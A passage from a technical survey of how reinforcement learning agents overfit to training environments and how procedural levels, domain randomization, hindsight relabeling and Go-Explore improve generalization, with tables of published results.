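| 10 levels, normal rewards | Succeeds | Gets stuck | Fails |
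| 1,000 levels, random rewards | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| 10,000 levels, normal rewards | Mostly succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The researchers picked these mazes by hand as illustrations, but they match the averages. The agent trained on ten levels could follow its usual route and correct small slips. When it started elsewhere in a maze it had solved many times, it spent the whole episode trapped in a corner, bumping into walls. The agent trained with random rewards had learned to find its way around from any starting point. It had memorized which objects were good in each level, and only a test on a new level could reveal this.

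The agent trained on ten levels solved one of its mazes even at a stickiness of 0.99, when the environment nearly always carried out the move the agent had chosen one step earlier. These late moves still tended to help because neighboring squares usually call for the same move. Another version of the rule repeats the last action the environment carried out, and at 0.99 it left every agent standing still almost all the time. Neither version separated the agents that generalized from those that didn't.

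Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate training and test levels, even for environments that already contain randomness.

### The same problem in simulated robots

A network might memorize the squares of a maze more easily than the smoothly changing positions of a robot. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018; a different Zhang) examined this in a parallel study, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 1 to 100 random seeds and tested them on 100 others. Each seed fixes the starting state and, in tasks with a target, the target's position.

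The number of seeds needed was often small, but it depended on the task:

- In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, about 10 seeds were enough.
- In Cartpole, where it balances a pole on a cart, the agent didn't overfit when it received four numbers describing the cart and pole. It did overfit when it received images.
- In Reacher, where a jointed arm touches a target, agents generalized well. In Thrower, where an arm throws a ball into a box, they overfit with fewer than 5 seeds.
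- In a harder Thrower with five boxes, only one of which was correct in a given episode, they overfit even with 100 seeds.

The study also tested agents on random rewards, dividing the possible states into three regions and multiplying the reward in some of them by a random number that differed for each seed. With one seed, agents in Cartpole and Thrower learned these arbitrary rewards easily. With 100 seeds, they couldn't memorize them all and instead learned the true reward, provided enough of it remained.

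The researchers then tested the Thrower agents outside their training conditions. They multiplied the starting state by up to 100, or added random noise to the observations. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better:

| Training seeds | Normal test | Start × 20 | Start × 100 | Noisy observations (variance 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101 | −101 | −110 | −115 |
| 5 | −53 | −54 | −65 | −106 |
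| 10 | −54 | −57 | −71 | −103 |
| 100 | −50 | −50 | −59 | −94 |

Agents trained on more seeds kept nearly all of their advantage when the starting states covered a wider range. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau describe a similar trend for noise, but it looks weaker in their numbers: the gap between agents trained on 1 seed and on 100 seeds shrank from about 50 points to about 20. The seeds had varied where the arm and the box were, not how accurately the agent could observe them, so it makes sense that training on more seeds helped little against noise.

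Overfitting also appeared with dense and sparse rewards. Cartpole gives the agent a point at every step. In another task, the agent uncovered a hidden picture of a handwritten digit piece by piece and received a single point for naming the digit correctly. Even after training on 10,000 pictures, it did worse on new pictures than on those it had trained on.

### Why training doesn't prefer the general rule

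With ten training levels, an agent only needs to tell ten situations apart. An object in the empty 9×9 room can lie on up to 81 squares, so the position of one harmful object will often identify the level. The network can learn a route for that position, such as four squares up and then left. On the training levels, this lookup scores the full 2.1 points, the same as the rule "collect the diamonds and avoid the harmful objects", so the training reward does not favor the rule.

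With 10,000 levels, a given object lies on any given square in about 120 of them, and the best route is different each time. An update that links that position to a particular move helps in some of these levels and hurts in others, so such updates probably mostly cancel. But an update that makes the agent more likely to move toward a diamond helps in nearly every level, so these updates add up. The network could still store a lot about individual levels, as the random-reward test showed, but the rule of moving toward diamonds is now easier to learn. How many levels an agent needs to learn such rules in richer games became a central question in research on procedural generation.

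Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues call what the ten-level agent learned a "soft" lookup table. It differs from the Brute's fixed list because a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The agent also chooses its actions partly at random during training, so it visits many states close to its usual route, and a later deviation from that route usually leaves it in a state similar to one it has already visited.

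Zhang, Ballas and Pineau point out that a simulator is a fixed program whose only noise comes from its random seed. They argue that with one seed and enough training, an agent will have seen all of that noise, and memorization is "inevitable". This seems too strong, since their own agents generalized from a single seed in Reacher and in the simple version of Cartpole. Some tasks are so regular that the easiest solution to learn is also a general one, but a designer can't count on this.

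### Atari agents in slightly different games

Many Atari games have built-in modes that slightly change the rules or graphics. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the standard mode of four games for 50 million frames and tested it in other modes of the same games. In Space Invaders with shields that move from side to side, it scored 259, while an agent trained in that mode from the start scored 754. In Breakout with invisible bricks, the scores were 43 and 68. The agents had learned something specific to the standard mode. But some of these modes are harder, so people might also have done worse in them.

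Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making the games easier, or at least no harder. They created the more than 200 variations in their collection, HackAtari, by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. They tested agents that had trained only on the original games, in most cases for 200 million frames, with sticky actions on.

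They also recruited more than 120 people who weren't professional players. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Here are some of the average scores before and after the change. IMPALA is an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of a game at once, and it used a more complex network than the others:

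| Change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player's character is red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: the opponent freezes after returning the ball | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

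People improved on 13 of the 15 altered games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, which did best among the standard agents, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games.

The Pong result shows how an agent can rely on a lookup by incidental features. The computer-controlled opponent moves up and down with the ball, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by Delfosse and others found that agents relied on the opponent's position to return the ball. This works on every point in the original game, but when the opponent freezes, its position no longer matches the ball's height, and DQN and PPO go from winning almost every point to losing most of them.

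The comparison with people is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The participants were beginners with plenty of room to improve, while many agents started near the top of the scale. People also played the altered version last and could keep learning during play, whereas the agents' policies were frozen. These differences could explain much of the human improvement, but they don't explain why an agent that scored 99 in Boxing did no better than random play after a color change.

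Some failures come partly from the reward, not only from a lack of variation. In Kangaroo, players are supposed to reach a baby kangaroo, but they can also earn points by punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues note that the agents prioritized fighting over the rescue. Removing the monkeys eliminated this behavior, which the dense reward had taught the agents.

The new colors in Boxing and Breakout didn't change the rules or rewards, which suggests that the cause was the unchanging appearance of the training games. Results from agents that received the positions and types of objects instead of raw images support this explanation. One of them scored 371 in the original Breakout and 390 with the red paddle and ball. But agents that received object data could still rely on shortcuts. Another agent, which received a list of the objects and their positions, saw its Pong score fall from 19 to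 −20 when the opponent froze.

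## 2017 to 2020: generated levels and randomized simulators

### A simple reward on difficult ground

From about 2017, researchers increasingly tried to prevent brittle policies by changing the training environment, usually by giving the agent a different version in every episode. An early argument for this came from work on simulated walking, where designers had usually trained walkers on flat ground with carefully tuned rewards. A slight change to such a reward could produce a strange gait. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) proposed keeping the reward simple and making the ground difficult instead.

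They trained three bodies: a two-legged walker that can't move sideways, a quadruped and a humanoid. A program built a new course for every episode out of hurdles, gaps, platforms, walls and rough ground, and the agent could sense the height of the terrain just ahead. At every step, the quadruped received the reward

r = v + 0.05·n − 0.01·‖u‖²

where v is its forward speed, n measures how upright its body is (from −1 to 1), and u stands for the torques at its joints. The formula has no term for jumping or turning. Yet the quadruped learned to jump over gaps, walk around walls, and tell the obstacles it could climb from those it had to avoid. The two-legged walker learned to crouch under platforms and to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself. These skills make sense given the reward: a quadruped pressed against a wall has a forward speed of zero, so it earns more by going around.

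Heess and colleagues give two reasons why varied terrain should help. First, easy obstacles let the agent succeed by chance and prepare it for harder ones. In one test, a walker improved faster on courses whose hurdles grew gradually taller than on courses that mixed low and high hurdles. Second, variety widens the difference in reward between good and bad solutions. On flat ground, a walker that barely lifts its feet may earn as much as one with a sturdier gait, but it will trip over hurdles.

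To test robustness, walkers and quadrupeds that had trained on either hurdles or flat ground were placed on rubble, slopes or surfaces with different friction, or had the strength of their joints changed. The agents could not observe any of these changes. Those that had trained on hurdles did notably better in some of the tests, though not in all. Results for the humanoid were less reliable, varying widely between runs with identical settings and still depending on details of the reward.

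The reward was simple but dense, since the agent received it at every step. The robustness test changed only the terrain, so it supports training on varied ground but doesn't show that an elaborate reward would have done worse there.

### CoinRun: how many levels are enough?

Procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a random seed, lets researchers measure how much variety an agent needs. They can train agents on different numbers of seeds and test them all on unseen seeds.

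*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game designed to measure generalization. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode. The reward is sparse because only the coin gives one, and a good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach it.

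The researchers trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Another group received a new random level in every episode, about 2 million in total. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with two convolutional networks: the small one that DQN had used on Atari games, and a deeper one from the IMPALA system. The table gives the percentage of levels solved:

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
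|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the generalization gap was about 33 percentage points for both networks. The small network still overfit with 16,000 levels. Its gap was 1.7 points, and it scored 2.4 points lower on new levels than agents trained on unlimited levels. The deeper network had almost no gap with 16,000 levels.

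The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In the small empty room that Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues had used, 1,000 levels were nearly enough. Cobbe and colleagues also tested mazes up to 25 squares wide, in which the agent sees only the area around it. After training on 16,000 of these mazes, agents solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones. The gap closed at around 128,000 mazes.

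### Procgen: why training scores rose too

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the approach to the 16 Procgen games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfit strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

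The games differ in reward density. Maze gives a single reward for reaching a piece of cheese, while Chaser, which resembles Pac-Man, gives a small reward for every orb the player collects. Agents overfit strongly on nearly all the games, so dense reward evidently didn't prevent overfitting. But the games also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish whether density makes overfitting somewhat better or worse.

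Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents without random levels, on a fixed sequence in which completing one level led to the next and any failure ended the episode, much as in an Atari game. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, even though their training scores had risen steadily.

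Beyond a certain number of levels, adding more also raised the *training* score in many of the games, even though a larger set is harder to memorize. In a variant of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents' training score was 14.0 with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Their score on new levels rose from 2.2 to 8.9 to 15.9.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an "implicit curriculum". Generated levels vary in difficulty, and an untrained agent will solve some of the easy ones by chance. If it has only a few levels, it can memorize their solutions, which won't help it much with the others. With thousands of levels, it has to learn skills that work in many of them, such as timing a jump, and can then use these skills to earn its first rewards on harder levels.

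The researchers inferred this explanation from the scores and did not test it, for example by removing the easy levels. But another result supports it. For each of eight games, they trained PPO on a single difficult level where a random player almost never finds a reward, and its average score was still zero after 200 million steps. So in these games, an agent may learn more easily from many levels than from one, even though it has more to learn.

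Repeating the experiment with training sets of many sizes for every game takes too much computation for routine tests, so Cobbe and colleagues recommend a single training set of 500 levels per game, or 200 for the easier version. Researchers still use the 200-level set, for instance in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

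### What the generator leaves out

Testing on new seeds can't detect a shortcut that works in every level the generator produces. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, and researchers later found that agents ran past it when it was somewhere else.

Levels made by people offer a harder test. For *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues wrote level generators for four games modeled on classics such as Frogger and The Legend of Zelda. Each game also came with five levels designed by people.

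Each generator had a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Some agents always trained at difficulty 1. For others, the setting started at 0, rose by 0.01 after every win and fell by 0.01 after every loss, so it could keep rising only while the agent won more than half of its episodes. (Later methods choose levels by estimating regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score.) These are the average scores on new generated levels at difficulty 1:

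| Game | Best possible | Always trained at difficulty 1 | Difficulty adjusted to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.57 |
| Zelda | 6.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Solarfox | 51.8 | 32.4 | 21.4 |
| Boulderdash | 29.8 | 8.3 | 4.9 |

Adjusting the difficulty made the biggest difference in Frogs, where the player must cross roads and rivers to win a single point. Agents trained with adjusted difficulty won 57% of the time, while those that always faced the hardest levels never learned to win. In Boulderdash, the adjusted difficulty got stuck at about 0.2 because the agent kept dying once boulders and enemies appeared. It never trained on hard levels, so it did worse on them than an agent that had faced them from the start.

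Transfer to the human-made levels varied even more. Agents trained on generated levels did about as well on the human-made ones in Solarfox, but won none of the human-made levels in Frogs.

In Zelda, agents trained on four of the human-made levels scored 1.9 out of a possible 8 on the fifth, while the best score there from training on generated levels was 1.0. On hard generated levels, agents trained on human-made levels scored 2.4, and those trained with adjusted difficulty for the same number of steps scored 4.3. So for the fifth human-made level, training on four levels of the same kind worked better than training on a practically endless supply of generated levels of a different kind.

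Justesen and colleagues compared the two kinds of level by generating 1,000 per game and plotting them alongside the human-made ones, placing similar levels close together. All five human-made Boulderdash levels were far from the generated ones, probably because the generator made cave-like maps while people had left a fixed amount of open space. One human-made Frogs level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produced. The other four human-made Frogs levels resembled some generated levels, and it's unclear why the agents also failed on those.

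The way a generator combines its parts can matter more than the number of levels. In *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) built a driving simulator that assembles maps from seven kinds of road block, such as curves, ramps and roundabouts. Its dense reward gave agents points for each bit of forward progress. Success on new maps rose as the number of training maps increased from 1 to 1,000. The researchers then compared agents trained on 300 maps of one block each with agents trained on 100 maps of three blocks each. Both groups learned their training maps, but the agents trained on single blocks did worse on new three-block maps.

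Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks should not rely purely on procedural generation. One problem is that a new seed usually changes the layout, the enemies and the background all at once, so you can't tell from a low score which of these the agent can't handle. This is easier to find out when each factor has its own setting, like the traffic density that Li and colleagues varied. Their agents trained at densities from 0 to 0.4 did better at 0.5 and 0.6 than agents trained only at 0.1.

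### Randomizing a robot's simulator

A similar problem arises in robotics, where a policy that works in a simulator may fail on a real robot. Friction, weight and motor strength are never quite the same in both, and training on the real robot is slow and wears it out. Domain randomization addresses this by randomly varying the simulator during training. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi, who in 1997 proposed slightly varying the parts of a simulator that have a basis in reality and completely randomizing the rest.

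Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used the method for vision by training a network to locate objects in simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network then located real objects to within 1.5 centimeters. The researchers reasoned that if the simulated images vary enough, the real world may look to the network like "just another variation".

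In 2018, OpenAI applied the method to a robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, wanted the hand to turn a block to a given orientation, then to another, and so on until it dropped the block. Their procedure had four main steps:

1. They measured the real hand and adjusted the simulator to match it as well as they could.
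2. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new physical values and kept them until the episode ended. It multiplied masses by a number between 0.5 and 1.5, for example, friction by 0.7 to 1.3 and the size of the block by 0.95 to 1.05.
3. During the episode, it added effects that the physics engine lacked, such as delayed actions, slack in the motors, noisy measurements and small random pushes.
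4. PPO trained a network with memory on these episodes, and the researchers ran the finished policy on the real hand without further training.

The reward was dense. At every step, the agent received the reduction in the angle between the block's orientation and its target. It also received 5 for reaching the target and −20 for dropping the block. The angle term has the potential-based form with γ = 1, so rocking the block back and forth adds nothing to the total.

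The network has memory because the physical values stay the same throughout an episode, so the agent can infer from its first few movements how the block behaves and adjust to it. After the agent had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the network's internal state correctly predicted in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

To find out which variations mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues removed them in groups, trained a new policy each time and ran it ten times on the real hand. A trial could reach at most 50 successful turns in a row:

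| Training simulator | Median turns | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 |
| No noise in the measurements | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No variation in physical values | 2 | 3.5 |
| No added effects such as delays | 2 | 3.5 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 |

Ten trials is a small sample, and with all randomizations the results ranged from 1 turn to 50, but the difference between 13 turns and 0 is too large to be chance. Even the best of these policies did much worse on the real hand than in the simulator, where its median was 50 turns.

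The policy also had trouble with objects that differed in ways the simulator had not varied. After extra training, the hand completed a median of 5 turns with an eight-sided prism. It completed only a few with a ball, perhaps because the researchers had not randomized anything related to rolling.

Randomization made training much slower. Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience in a fixed simulator, while reaching the same performance in the randomized one took about 100 years. With thousands of processors running in parallel, the fixed version took 1.5 hours of real time and the randomized version took 50.

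### Letting the ranges widen automatically

Researchers still had to choose the ranges, which took months of adjusting the simulator and testing on the robot. A policy trained on ranges that are too narrow fails on the real hand, but if the ranges are too wide from the start, the agent rarely succeeds and has little to learn from. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced this manual work with an algorithm called automatic domain randomization.

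Training starts in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand, so each range contains only one value. Suppose the range for the block's size has since widened to 54 to 56 millimeters. To test the upper limit, the algorithm sets the size to exactly 56 in some episodes, draws all other values at random from their own ranges, and counts the agent's successes. After enough of these episodes, it averages the counts. If the average is above an upper threshold, the algorithm raises the limit a little, perhaps to 56.5. If the average is below a lower threshold, it lowers the limit. The algorithm adjusts both limits of every range in this way, so the environment becomes more varied only as fast as the agent can cope.

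By the end of training, the block's size ranged from 46 to 64 millimeters and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s². In 2018, the size had varied by only 5% in either direction. These are the results for the block, again out of a maximum of 50 and with ten trials on the real hand:

| Policy | Training time | Mean in simulation | Mean on real hand | Median on real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | – | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
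| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | – | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, ranges from 2018 | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Best policy, automatic ranges | Months | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The 2018 policy was brittle. A year later, its median had fallen from 13 turns to 2, presumably because the researchers had modified the hand and its surroundings. The two policies that trained for 13.8 days give the clearest comparison, because they differ only in their ranges. They performed about equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges did about five times better on the real hand. The best policy had far more computation as well as wider ranges, so its lead over the others can't all be due to variety.

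Widening the ranges gradually also sped up learning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with fixed ranges, the ones trained on the widest ranges learned most slowly. They suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a new agent would succeed too rarely to learn. In that case, too much variety would have the same effect as a reward that is too sparse.

The researchers then had the hand solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software computed which faces to turn, and the policy only carried out the moves. Solving the test scramble took 43 successful moves, counting both face turns and flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed the full sequence in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6 of 10. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors. When the face positions were estimated from camera images instead, the policy never completed the sequence. A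 policy trained with the randomization ranges from 2018 averaged fewer than two moves. Training for the cube took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Robotics researchers still use both versions of the method. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a set of simulated training environments, randomizes a cube's mass and friction to train a cheaper robotic hand to turn it. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in simulation remains the main method for turning objects in the hand, and that a language model can now choose the randomization ranges about as well as people can.

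### Changing the learner instead

A researcher can also try to make the learner less prone to memorizing, without changing the environment. Supervised learning, where a network learns from labeled examples, had long relied on methods that do this. Reinforcement learning researchers seldom used them, probably because they bring no visible benefit when an agent is tested on its training levels.

Cobbe and colleagues tried four of them on CoinRun, using 500 training levels and the deeper network:

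- L2 regularization penalizes large parameter values.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.
- Data augmentation alters the images, in this case by covering parts of the screen with randomly colored rectangles.
- Batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network.

All four improved results on new levels, but none closed the gap. Dropout helped less than L2 regularization. Combining the three methods other than dropout was only slightly better than using the best one alone, which suggests they address much the same weakness.

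Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these methods, although the agents that acted more randomly also trained for twice as long. This result could still be consistent with the maze experiments of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, in which agents overfit despite sticky actions, because noise can make memorization harder without preventing it.

With 500 training levels, switching from the small network to the deeper one also raised the score on new levels from 70.5% to 80.3%, and an even larger version scored higher. But the deeper network solved 99.2% of its training levels, leaving a gap of 19 points. With only 100 training levels, it did no better on new levels than the small network.

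Increasing the number of training levels from 500 to 16,000 raised the small network's score on new levels by 17 points, while changing the network at 500 levels raised the score by 10. With both changes, the score reached 97.8%. When a generator can easily produce more levels, it makes sense to add them before changing the learner. Changes to the learner matter more when new environments are hard to build or when the generator produces the wrong kind of level, as with the human-made Zelda levels.

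Learning from varied environments also depended on the network's size and memory. In Procgen, a small network almost completely failed to learn from the varied levels, while wider versions of a deeper network learned faster and did better on new levels. In the robot hand experiments, policies with and without memory learned equally well in a simulator without randomization. After training with all randomizations, the policy with memory managed a median of 13 turns on the real hand, while those without it managed 3 or 4.

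## 2017 to 2026: learning from sparse rewards, and how varied states help

Varied environments help an agent only if it earns a reward at least occasionally. When rewards were too rare, designers had usually added more, which risked rewarding the wrong behavior. From 2017, several research groups tried to get agents to learn from rewards for success alone, some by changing the learning algorithm and others by changing the training environment. In several of these experiments, more varied states made a sparse reward easier to learn from.

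### Treating a miss as a hit

Suppose a hockey player shoots at a net and the puck passes to the right of it. A standard algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) points out that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, and presents a method that lets an agent learn from this.

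The policy receives a goal as part of its input, so one network can learn to reach many goals. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a goal and a starting state, and let the agent play an episode.
2. Store every step in a memory, together with the goal and the reward. The reward is 0 if the goal is met after the step and −1 if it isn't.
3. Pick one or more states that the agent reached in the same episode. Store the steps again as if these had been the goals, with the rewards recalculated.
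4. Train the network on random samples from the memory.

Changing the goal afterward is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do. The learning algorithm must be able to use experience gathered while the agent was pursuing a different goal, which DQN can do but basic REINFORCE can't.

A small puzzle shows the effect. The agent sees a row of bits, flips one bit per step and has to match a target row. Suppose it starts at 000 with the target 111, and flips the first bit, the third bit and then the first bit again:

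| Step | New state | Reward for goal 111 | Reward for goal 001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 101 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 001 | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every step looks equally bad. If the goal is changed to 001, the same episode is a success, and the network can learn from it how flipping a bit brings a row closer to a target. The network still has to generalize from 001 to 111.

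With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that starts by acting at random will practically never see a reward other than −1. A bonus for visiting new states wouldn't help much, because there are far too many to visit. DQN alone solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits, and DQN with relabeled goals solved it with up to 50.

Relabeling reduces spatial sparsity because every episode succeeds at some goal, and it doesn't change what counts as success. The designer doesn't have to guess what progress looks like, but does need a way to determine which goal a given state satisfies. This is easy when the goal is a position for a box, but it's less clear which goal a lost game of chess satisfies.

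### Sparse and shaped rewards on a robot arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck to slide it to a target out of the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The positions of the object and the target varied between episodes. DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous movements, solved none of the tasks with the sparse reward. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With relabeled goals, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

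For each step, the best version chose four or eight replacement goals from states that the agent reached later in the same episode. It was the only version to solve the sliding task almost perfectly. Using more than eight made the results worse because too little of the memory then concerned the original goals.

The researchers also replaced the sparse reward with shaped ones of the form

r = λ·(distance before the step)^p − (distance after the step)^p

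where the distance is between the object and its target. With λ = 1, this rewards the agent for bringing the object closer. With λ = 0, it penalizes whatever distance remains. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that no reward of this form led to success on any task, with or without relabeling.

They suggest two reasons. The first is that reducing the distance is a different objective from ending within a few centimeters of the target. The second is that a shaped reward penalizes the agent for moving the box the wrong way, so an agent that can't yet control the box may learn to leave it alone, as some of their agents did.

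This is evidence against simple distance rewards for these tasks, not against dense rewards in general. A year later, some of the same researchers trained OpenAI's robot hand with a dense reward for turning the block closer to its target orientation. But successful rewards for handling objects were often more complicated. One used to train a robot to stack bricks had five terms, which its designers had to weight carefully.

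Varying the goals also helped. When the target stayed in the same place in every episode, relabeling still improved on plain DDPG, but the agent learned more slowly than when the target's position varied between episodes. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore recommend training on several goals even when only one matters.

If an agent never moves the box, relabeling can only teach it to leave the box where it is. In the lifting task, half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out these starts, and relabeling alone then always failed. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the agent could learn without them if the target was sometimes on the table instead of in the air, which again made the goals more varied.

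The method also didn't prevent brittleness. On a real robot, the lifting policy failed in 3 of 5 trials because of small errors in the box's estimated position. After the researchers retrained it with random errors of about a centimeter in its observations, it succeeded in all 5. Five trials are very few, but the result is consistent with experience with domain randomization. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) combined domain randomization with relabeled goals and a sparse reward.

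Later work extended relabeling to methods related to REINFORCE. In the comparisons in *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), adding hindsight helped every time, but finding the version that suited a given environment took experimentation.

### Returning before exploring

Relabeling uses whatever state the agent reaches, but some tasks require a long, specific sequence of moves, and an agent that gets partway by luck may never get there again. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) attribute this to algorithms forgetting promising states they have visited and to random exploratory actions disrupting the return. If a return trip takes 100 correct moves and the agent replaces 5% of its moves with random ones, only 0.6% of trips will have no moves replaced.

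Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places and separates returning from exploring. In Atari games, it works like this:

1. Shrink each screen image to a coarse gray picture, and treat all frames that produce the same picture as one "cell".
2. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
3. Restore the saved state of the game at that cell, which puts the agent back there immediately.
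4. Take up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that the agent keeps moving in one direction.
5. Add any new cells to the archive, with the list of actions that led to them. If a cell is already there, keep whichever list scores higher or is shorter.

This stage uses no policy. Like the Brute, it produces a list of actions that works only because the game responds identically every time. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore add a second stage, called robustification, in which they train a network on the best lists with sticky actions switched on. The agent first practices from a point near the end of a recorded list, where the reward is close, and moves to earlier starting points as it improves.

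The researchers ran both stages on eleven games that had been hard for earlier algorithms. These are the average scores for five of them:

| Game | Average human | Best earlier algorithm | Recorded lists | Trained network, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
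| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

The networks beat the average human score in all eleven games. They also outscored the recorded lists in seven of them, partly because each network trained on lists from ten separate searches and could follow the best list.

The second stage removes only the brittleness that sticky actions can expose. Ecoffet and colleagues tested the networks on the same games used for training, so the scores don't show whether the networks could handle a changed layout.

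Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The only reward came when the object reached the right shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a bonus for reaching new situations, such as touching the object, never learned to grasp it reliably, even with 50 times as much training as Go-Explore needed for its search. After the second stage, Go-Explore's policies put the object on the right shelf in 99% of trials.

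A thorough search will also find mistakes in the reward. In an earlier version, described in *Go-Explore* (2019), the highest-scoring list of actions exploited a little-known bug in Montezuma's Revenge in 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level. The researchers removed those lists before training a network, which they could do only because they had noticed the bug.

Restoring a saved state is impossible outside a simulator, so Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that trains a network to return to a chosen cell. With cells based on the agent's room and position instead of the screen image, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The two-stage method, with similar cells and saved states, averaged 1,731,645. Restoring saved states was clearly a big advantage, although the two versions trained differently and the version without saved states was still improving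 when training stopped.

### Changing the world instead of the reward

Most training setups return the agent to a starting state after each attempt, but a household robot stuck in a corner gets no such reset. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn in one endless episode, with a reward of 100 each time they complete the task. They asked which properties of the training environment make such learning possible, rather than how to improve the algorithm.

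They compared two changes:

- Environment shaping makes the world helpful at first, by changing its starting state or its rules. The help may fade by itself, as when the agent has eaten all the easy prey.
- Dynamism makes the world change more at random, whatever the agent does. Formally, it raises the entropy of the transitions, which measures how unpredictable the next state is. The changes don't have to favor the agent.

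They tested both in five tasks:

| Task | Environment shaping | Dynamism |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting: pick up an axe and catch a deer | Some deer walk toward the agent | Deer move at random more often |
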